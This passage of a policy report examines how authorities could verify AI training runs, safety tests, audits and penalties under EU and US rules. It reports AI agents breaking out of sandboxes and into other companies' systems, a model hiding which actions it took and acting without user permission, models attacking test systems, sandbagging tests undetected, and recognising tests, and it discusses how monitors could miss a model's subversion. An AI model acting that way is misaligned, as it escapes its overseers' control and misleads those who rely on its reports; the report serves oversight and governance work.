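On-site inspections remain the most direct method, and both surveys describe them as ready to use. But inspectors have to do more than read labels. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme included setting up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already shipped. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An inspector who had switched on a few servers and read the chips' identifiers electronically would have been much harder to fool.

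#### Whistleblowers

Large training runs involve many people, any of whom could report a concealed run. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews with staff have similar strengths and limits.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply the same idea to chip smuggling. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends a similar programme for reporting unauthorised training runs.

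#### Runs spread over many sites

A developer might also spread one run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Rahman recommends several countermeasures and judges how well each would work against a company or a government.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
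| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

For the memory rule, Rahman suggests registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Most research workstations and single servers would fall below that threshold. Investigators could also trace payments, as they do with tax fraud, because a private company would find it hard to conceal the purchase of so many chips. The inspections have a precedent in an agreement that began in 2011, under which the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear sites.

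### What a domestic regulator needs

A domestic regulator can require companies to hand over records and can penalise them for lying, so it doesn't need physical or cryptographic proof of everything. For declared runs, it could rely on billing records, hashed logs and compute accounts, and re-run training only for disputes and totals close to the threshold. Ansari likewise finds billing data, customer checks and workload classification well suited to domestic rules.

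To find undeclared runs, the same regulator would need customer checks that combine figures from different cloud companies, a protected channel for whistleblowers, and a list of who owns large numbers of chips. The list may be the most important, because without it the regulator can't tell which companies have failed to report. The EU already has this problem with its data centre database.

Governments that distrust each other can't use one another's courts or accept one another's records without checking them, so they have a reason to pay for satellites, their own probes, neutral data centres and, eventually, secure counters and guarantee processors. A domestic regulator could manage without any of these. The methods that rely on people could start soonest between states too, but they are weakest against a government that can imprison its citizens for talking to inspectors.

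## How to check that a required test or audit was done properly

Once an authority knows that a training run took place and how large it was, it has to decide whether the developer met the legal duties attached to the run. A missing report is easy to spot, but the quality of a test or audit is harder to judge, because a developer can carry one out on time, file the paperwork and still learn almost nothing about the model.

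### When a developer can test

Before a training run, the model doesn't exist yet, so any evidence a developer has comes from other models. It can train smaller ones with the same methods and see how they behave. Scaling laws let the developer predict the large model's loss fairly well, but not when a particular ability will appear, as GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic showed. Smaller runs are more useful for testing the training setup, for example to check whether a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) keeps a model off the internet, or whether a model can earn high scores by cheating.

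The developer can test checkpoints during the run. A checkpoint from pre-training hasn't learned to follow instructions, so testers usually have to fine-tune a copy before they can see what it can do. Training normally continues during testing, so if a test takes two weeks of a 90-day run, the model has had another 16% of its training by the time the result arrives.

After the run, the developer can test the finished model before its own staff use it widely, and again before release. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that company policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI has since added a step for internal use. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that its model Astra had to pass an alignment test before more employees could use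 it. (Alignment means that a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends this to a safety review whenever a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

A test before release can change what a developer does. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission. But *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Most of the computation behind the cancelled model would then carry over into later ones. A law meant to influence the training run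 itself would need to require evidence earlier.

### Testing at set steps of compute

Requiring a new test each time training compute grows by a fixed factor can provide earlier evidence. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a run. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so if a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double.

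Requiring a test at each fourfold increase in training compute leaves long gaps. If a run uses 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace over 90 days, a test due at 2.5×10^25 FLOP falls on day 23. The next is due at 10^26 FLOP, on the last day, so the model trains for more than two months without a test. Requiring a test at each doubling would add one at 5×10^25 FLOP, on day 45, but there would still be no test in the second half of the run until the last day.

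The rule could also miss large gains from small amounts of training, like those Epoch AI described in OpenAI's o1. For this reason, Anthropic also promised to test every three months. An outside inspector would have struggled to enforce the fourfold part, even with a count of chip-hours, because effective compute depends on the developer's own estimate of how much its algorithms have improved.

Anthropic loosened the rule in October 2024. A model then needed a full assessment if its effective compute had grown fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Under its current policy, from February 2026, Anthropic relies instead on periodic Risk Reports, in which it describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them.

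The EU's Code of Practice is more flexible because signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests. These can include amounts of compute, dates, and decisions to give more people access. Each company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, so an inspector can compare them with the dates on the test results. If the framework lists too few trigger points, the inspector can do little except challenge the justification.

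OpenAI now wants to replace compute steps with steps in capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level. The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is calculated from the average loss per token:

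perplexity = e^(average loss)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike compute, perplexity automatically reflects better algorithms and data. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

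Models' average losses are hard to compare partly because developers' software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,400, but one developer's software splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500. The average losses are 2.0 and 1.6, and the perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. The second model looks much better only because its loss is divided among more tokens. An authority could fix this by prescribing the text and measuring loss per letter instead of per token. It would still have to run the measurement itself, or watch someone else do it, because OpenAI's published figures come from the company's internal code and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them.

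### The run that OpenAI held back

In 2026 OpenAI came closer than any law has to setting a condition that a single training run must meet before it can proceed. In July the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this policy committed the company to pausing development at that level.

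OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced two delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. In the meantime, staff ran smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check that safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment.

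OpenAI also cut riskier training jobs off from the internet and made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if monitoring flags a serious breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it first put the new safety and security requirements in place. The post includes some encouraging results for Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could avoid solving by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

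Those results are only indirect evidence about the held run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. A new version can score worse than the last, as GPT-6.1 Astra did on alignment a few weeks later. The post does not include the results of the smaller runs, specify what result would have kept the large run on hold, or name an outside reviewer. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI announced a delay and later announced its end, but not that the evidence justified the restart.

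An incident in September also casts doubt on whether the new requirements were enough. During training, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The second pause counts in favour of OpenAI's monitoring and its willingness to stop. It also shows why an authority would want to see the evidence before a restart instead of relying on the developer's confidence.

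A delay alone is easier to verify than a requirement to pass a test before training starts. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has said that it will delay pre-training its next frontier models by six weeks, and that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. An inspector could use chip records to confirm that no large run started in those six weeks. But the company can comply with this kind of delay just by waiting, whatever it learns in the meantime.

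### Safety cases before a run

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal requirement, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where a safety case accompanies a system from development until after it enters service.

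OpenAI's guidelines are more specific than most company policies. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should check training data by hand as well as with software, attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run, and store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run.

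All of those reviewers work for the developer. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that one level of management does not decide alone. By November, OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them in full without making a case for a pre-training run or a release.

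A safety case gives an inspector a list of claims to attack. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, has agreed to assess four of them at OpenAI. All four bear on whether a model could be working covertly against its developer:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it to try.
3. It has not tried during internal use.
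4. If it did reason about subversion, monitors would notice.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide what it is doing, an inspector would see the same clean record in tests and in the office whether the model was trustworthy or just careful not to get caught. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that when testers told it to, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. This does not show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it does mean the fourth claim needs better support than the others before an inspector accepts any of them.

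Few regulators could do this work today. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that methods were at an early stage, that nobody knew how to give reliable assurance for more dangerous future systems, and that regulators would need to build the capacity to review safety cases. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. For now, a regulator could require a safety case and check that the evidence it cites exists, but could rarely say with confidence that the argument succeeds.

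### Why a completed test can be weak

The most common weakness is lack of effort. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly report that it can't, while one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A criminal can also try 100 times. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning raise the success rate further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

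Tests of behaviour have a similar problem, because no finite number of good results rules out a bad one. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks would produce about 300 incidents. With 1,000 clean tests, the limit falls to about 0.3%. A report that a model "never" misbehaved is therefore of little use unless it gives the number of tests.

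Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a good result then shows only how the model behaves when it suspects someone is watching. OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should track how often models recognise a test and set a rate at which this blocks the run. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the guidelines do not solve this problem.

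A test can also be too narrow. A model that behaves well for ten minutes may not do so over ten hours, when a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody authorised. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after it behaved in ways its safeguards were not designed to handle. The company concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks match real use in kind and length, and it wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.

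A model can also score too high on a test if it saw the questions in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, which was much more convincing evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

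The developer usually decides which results to report, and this can turn a fail into a pass even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose a model is safe enough to release if it scores below 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Its average score is 22%, but it scores below 20% on a quarter of attempts. A developer that tests it once has a 25% chance of a pass, while one that tests it five times and reports only the lowest score has a 76% chance. The inspector can detect this only by seeing all five scores.

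### What an inspector should ask for

Most of these weaknesses leave traces in records that a developer has or could easily keep. An inspector should ask for at least the following:

- **The test plan, with a date earlier than the results.** It should name the tests, the pass mark and what happens after a fail.
- **Hashes of the tested checkpoint and the released model.** If they differ, the developer should explain what it changed and why the result still holds.
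- **The set-up.** The inspector needs to know which tools the model had and which safeguards were on. Astra's ExploitBench results, for example, come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get.
- **The effort.** This includes the number of attempts, the computation allowed for each, any fine-tuning, and how long skilled people worked on it.
- **Every result,** including repeats and tests that the developer abandoned.
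- **Signs that the model recognised the test,** with separate scores for the attempts in which it showed none.
- **Full transcripts of some attempts.** The inspector should choose them, from storage that the developer can't edit.
- **The decision.** Minutes should show who saw the results, who objected and what they decided.
- **The alert log for the run,** with the time of each alert, each response and each pause.

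These records let an inspector catch careless work and some dishonesty without any special equipment. To catch more, the inspector could pick a few tests at random and watch the developer repeat them. This needs far less computation than repeating part of the training.

The inspector could also bring tests that the developer has never seen, so the model couldn't have been prepared for them, either by staff or through its training data. The classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 has this advantage, but outsiders can't judge whether the test is any good.

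### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check whether the developer followed its own rules, or whether the rules and tests were good enough. The first is ordinary compliance work. If the developer's framework commits it to certain tests before each release, the auditor looks for the results and their dates. The second needs people who can judge the quality of the tests. If a law requires only the first, a developer with a weak framework can pass the audit, because it wrote the standard it has to meet.

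Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028 under SB 315. A yearly audit suits security arrangements and decision-making procedures, which change slowly, but it is too slow to affect a particular training run. Suppose an auditor examines each calendar year and reports three months after it ends. If a developer starts a run in January 2028 and releases the model in April, the auditor's findings would appear in spring 2029, when the model may already be out of date.

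California has focused on who may do the checking. Lehane describes two bills that the legislature had passed and sent to Governor Newsom by 9 September 2026. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI endorsed both, though it would prefer Congress to set one national standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access to secrets.

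A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Under a similar arrangement, auditors approved by the EPA verified millions of fraudulent fuel credits. An authority could assign auditors itself, make developers change them every few years, or collect the fees and pay the auditors from a common fund. Independent auditors are also hard to find for frontier AI, because few people outside the developers are qualified to judge the work, and many of those people have worked for a developer or may want to.

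A government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The argument is strong while there are so few laboratories, but it depends on the government being able to hire the assessors. A private market could grow more easily if a law covered dozens of companies.

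An auditor needs a standard to apply. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would probably produce usable standards sooner than a regulator starting alone. But the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits, so a regulator should treat its standards as a draft.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

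An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, which avoids the delay of a yearly audit. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Evaluators get access to what each assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Unlike an employee, an evaluator may have to show that an unexpected lead falls within the assignment before following it up.

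Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

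These terms are better than a confidential audit because readers will at least learn where the gaps are. But the terms still leave OpenAI with considerable control over the evidence the public sees. Employees' accounts may be most valuable when they contradict the official records, and a company has the most reason not to confirm those accounts. A law could address this by requiring the complete report to go to a regulator and letting the company remove secrets only from the public version.

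Embedded evaluators could check much of what outsiders can't see in OpenAI's August restart of a large training run. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and OpenAI presents them as a complement to its safety cases. But the agreements with evaluators came more than two months after the run resumed. They are also voluntary and temporary, so they don't give anyone outside the company a right to examine the next run before it starts.

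### Duties set as a share of compute

A law could avoid judging the quality of safety work by requiring a minimum amount of it. Compute is a convenient unit because large developers already record which jobs use their chips. OpenAI's two best-known figures for how much it devotes to safety are both 20%, but they measure very different things.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing several unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

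An inspector would have had trouble proving a breach because the pledge was so vague. Fortune's sources did not know whether the team should get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and the rest at the end. The pledge also referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 chips and then doubles its total every year, those 20 chips fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. The company would have kept its pledge, but most people who heard "20%" would feel misled.

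The second figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI said its new monitoring required compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model performs when it produces answers or actions. The percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its total compute that is. Monitoring would add 4% to the total if monitored inference made up a fifth of it, and 1% if it made up a twentieth.

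Even when the total is clear, the share depends on what counts as safety work. The table shows how an invented company might classify 100 units of compute under three definitions.

| Work | Compute used | Alignment research only | Plus testing and monitoring | Anything that makes models safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
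| Monitoring its own agents | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Training models to be honest and refuse harmful requests | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Making it harder to cheat during reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Using models to find holes in its own security | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Everything else | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety share | | 2% | 8% | 20% |

The company could report 2% or 20% without falsifying any chip-hours. The disputed items are hard to classify because they serve two purposes. A model that can't earn rewards by cheating is safer, but it is also a better programmer, so the company would do much of this work anyway. OpenAI's smaller runs in August raise the same question, because they produced evidence about safety and the company presumably also learned things from them that will help it build stronger models.

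A broad definition would let a developer meet the duty by relabelling ordinary work, while a narrow one could discourage useful work outside it or lead to research that nobody uses, like the idle batteries in China. Casper and colleagues propose exempting safety training when developers count a model's compute, but developers could relabel ordinary training to qualify for that exemption too.

A fixed share also penalises efficiency. If the invented company found a way to monitor its agents equally well with half the computation, its safety share would fall from 20 units in 100 to 18 in 98, or about 18%, which would breach a 20% rule. An authority could instead require that monitoring cover every run in which a model uses tools and catch a set proportion of violations. Inspectors could check this by planting violations and counting how many the system flags.

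## Powers, penalties and staff: what happens when a duty is not met

An inspector needs the legal power to demand a developer's test plans, transcripts and alert logs, and enough staff to read them. The European Commission has the widest powers over developers of large models, and it first used them in August 2026. American states mostly rely on attorneys general to sue developers. By early December 2026, no authority in the EU or the United States had announced a penalty for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models or the state laws on frontier AI.

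### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission supervises model developers through its AI Office. It would normally use its powers in the order below, but it can impose a fine without going through every step first.

| AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information from the developer |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and if necessary its source code |
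| Article 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A request from the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the possible fines for a false answer, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can move on to an evaluation. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. For example, a developer that used 3×10^25 FLOP to train a model but told the Commission it used 8×10^24 could be fined both for the false answer and for failing to notify.

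It may be hard to show that a developer's answer was false. Article 91 covers only the model's developer, so it doesn't appear to let the Commission demand billing records directly from a cloud company. The Commission can ask the developer for its copies, but it then loses much of the benefit of checking the answer against records held by another company.

The Commission's right to enter buildings is also limited. According to a 2025 commentary on JD Supra, the Commission could not conduct interviews or inspections under the Act unless it took on the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that normally checks products. Amendments in July 2026 gave the Commission inspection powers over some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. It could therefore presumably inspect OpenAI's offices in a case about ChatGPT. Nobody has tested whether it could use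 its findings in a case about how OpenAI trained the underlying model.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies before a model reaches the market. A Commission official said the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is in tension with the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as starting with pre-training. If the official's view prevails, the Commission may be unable to do much about a badly tested model until it is released or escapes and affects the EU market.

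### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which probably explains the later date.

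The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A second set of questions concerned copyright and developers' training data. The published accounts include no questions about training compute, so the Commission may not yet have checked any developer's count.

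Reports also differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq say more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the Commission's own figure of more than 30, which seems to cover both the safety and the copyright questions. In October Virkkunen said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), so the total was probably around 30. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

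Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had replied to the safety questions and that the AI Office was studying their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

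Both companies had already reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that information requests always come first and that opening investigations is "also possible", so Punto Informatico's description of the requests as an investigation is premature.

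A fine for refusing to answer would take time too. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Three months after the first letters, the Commission had only reached a second round of questions. In those three months, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, released Astra and cancelled the release of Astra's successor.

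### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For comparison, Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims about its models. To give the same attention to each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions, the unit would need about 60 people working on nothing else.

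The unit does have outside help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on other developers' models, and for reports from whistleblowers. These channels could be very useful to a small unit, because an engineer who knows that a test never took place can save inspectors months of reading. Someone still has to turn the tip into evidence that would hold up if challenged in the EU's courts.

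A small unit can also concentrate on fewer companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models and act before a major incident. She also expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

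### Penalties under state law

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make certain false statements or don't follow their own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek it. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will allow the attorney general there to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

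An attorney general can demand documents during an investigation, but SB 53 doesn't give the state anything like the Commission's power to evaluate a model. To prove that a developer broke its own framework, the state would have to compare the developer's internal records with what it promised in the framework. The case would be easy if the developer had promised to run a named test before every release and had no results, but if it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it could argue that almost any test was enough.

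The phrase "per violation" could matter more than the $1 million limit. If a developer skips one promised test on five models, a court might count one violation or five, though even five would carry at most $5 million in penalties.

### Evidence nobody has to keep

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. The records a prosecutor needs may therefore no longer exist.

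Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test on 1 March. The developer discovers this on 3 March and reports it to California on 17 March, within the 15-day limit. In May, the state asks for the agents' transcripts to find out whether staff had ignored earlier warnings, but the developer's software routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days. The developer has met its reporting duty, and the state has only the developer's summary of what happened. Other laws punish companies for destroying records when they expect a lawsuit, but routine deletion before they expect one is usually lawful.

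Keeping the evidence would be cheap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit format, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Transcripts of test agents are mostly text and take up little space. The stronger objections are about privacy and security. Transcripts from normal use can contain customers' secrets, and every stored checkpoint is another copy that someone could steal. A law could deal with much of this by requiring developers to keep the files on their own premises, give the authority only the hashes, and delete the files after a fixed period.

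A company should have to keep its test records for at least as long as the authority has to bring a case. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules for the AI systems that the Commission now supervises directly. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain steps in an investigation would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a company deleted its test records after one year, the Commission could have very little evidence for a case it might still have nine years to bring.

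*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, likewise says that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A retention rule would also help honest developers by letting them show what they knew and when.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The White House accord contains no penalties, but a company that signs it makes a public promise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that break that promise. The FTC wouldn't need a new AI law, because it can already act against businesses that deceive consumers.

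This would work best for specific promises, such as the one to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. It would be much harder to show that a company's internal controls were not "robust". The Cato Institute asks who would decide this, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which isn't obvious for a statement about board committees.

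The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order telling the company to stop and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order about privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. This method can produce a large penalty, but seven years is a long time in AI development.

The Cato Institute mainly worries that the government has too much discretion. The accord doesn't limit what officials may do to a company that doesn't comply, so they could use export controls or other pressure instead of going to court. A developer might obey the accord because it fears this, but it couldn't know in advance what would count as a breach or what the punishment would be.

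### Whether a fine outweighs the gain

A developer that cares only about money will skip a test if it gains more than it expects to lose:

expected penalty = chance of being fined × size of the fine

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 11 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.41 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

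To see what these fines might deter, suppose a developer with the same revenue has a new model that will increase its revenue by 5%, and a required test would delay the release by two weeks. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, skipping it is worth:

$47 billion × 0.05 × 2/52 ≈ $90 million

The last column of the table shows how likely a fine has to be before skipping the test stops paying.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Chance of a fine needed |
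|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | Not enough even if certain |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 34 minutes | Not enough even if certain |
| EU, 3% of $10 billion | $300 million | 2.3 days | 30% |
| EU, 3% of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | 11 days | 6.4% |

The third row is there because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer had earned $10 billion that year (an invented figure), the largest possible fine would be a much smaller share of its current revenue. Fast growth therefore weakens the penalty as the developer becomes more important. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover.

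The chance of a fine is lower than the chance of getting caught, because the authority also has to prove the breach and decide to punish it. If detection, proof and the decision to punish each have a 50% chance, the chance of a fine is 12.5%. The expected penalty is then about $176 million at the full 3%, enough to deter the developer in the example. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. At a tenth of it, the expected penalty is about $18 million, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the test.

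The state penalties look better suited to duties that cost little to meet. If a developer would save $50,000 in staff time by not filing a report, a $1 million penalty would deter it if the chance of a fine is above 5%. A missing report is also easy to prove. California's penalty is therefore reasonable for reporting duties but far too small for a duty to run a test that could delay an important release.

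An authority could raise the expected penalty by making fines bigger or more certain. Power plants in the Acid Rain Program owe a set amount for each excess ton they emit, without anyone having to prove fault, and the same approach would suit late notification of a training run. The authority could charge by the day for a continuing breach. The EU now has daily penalties for the AI systems it supervises directly, and Rijo puts them at 5%. If this means 5% of average daily turnover, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, a company with annual revenue of $47 billion would owe up to $6.4 million a day until it complied.

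### Reputation, liability and market access

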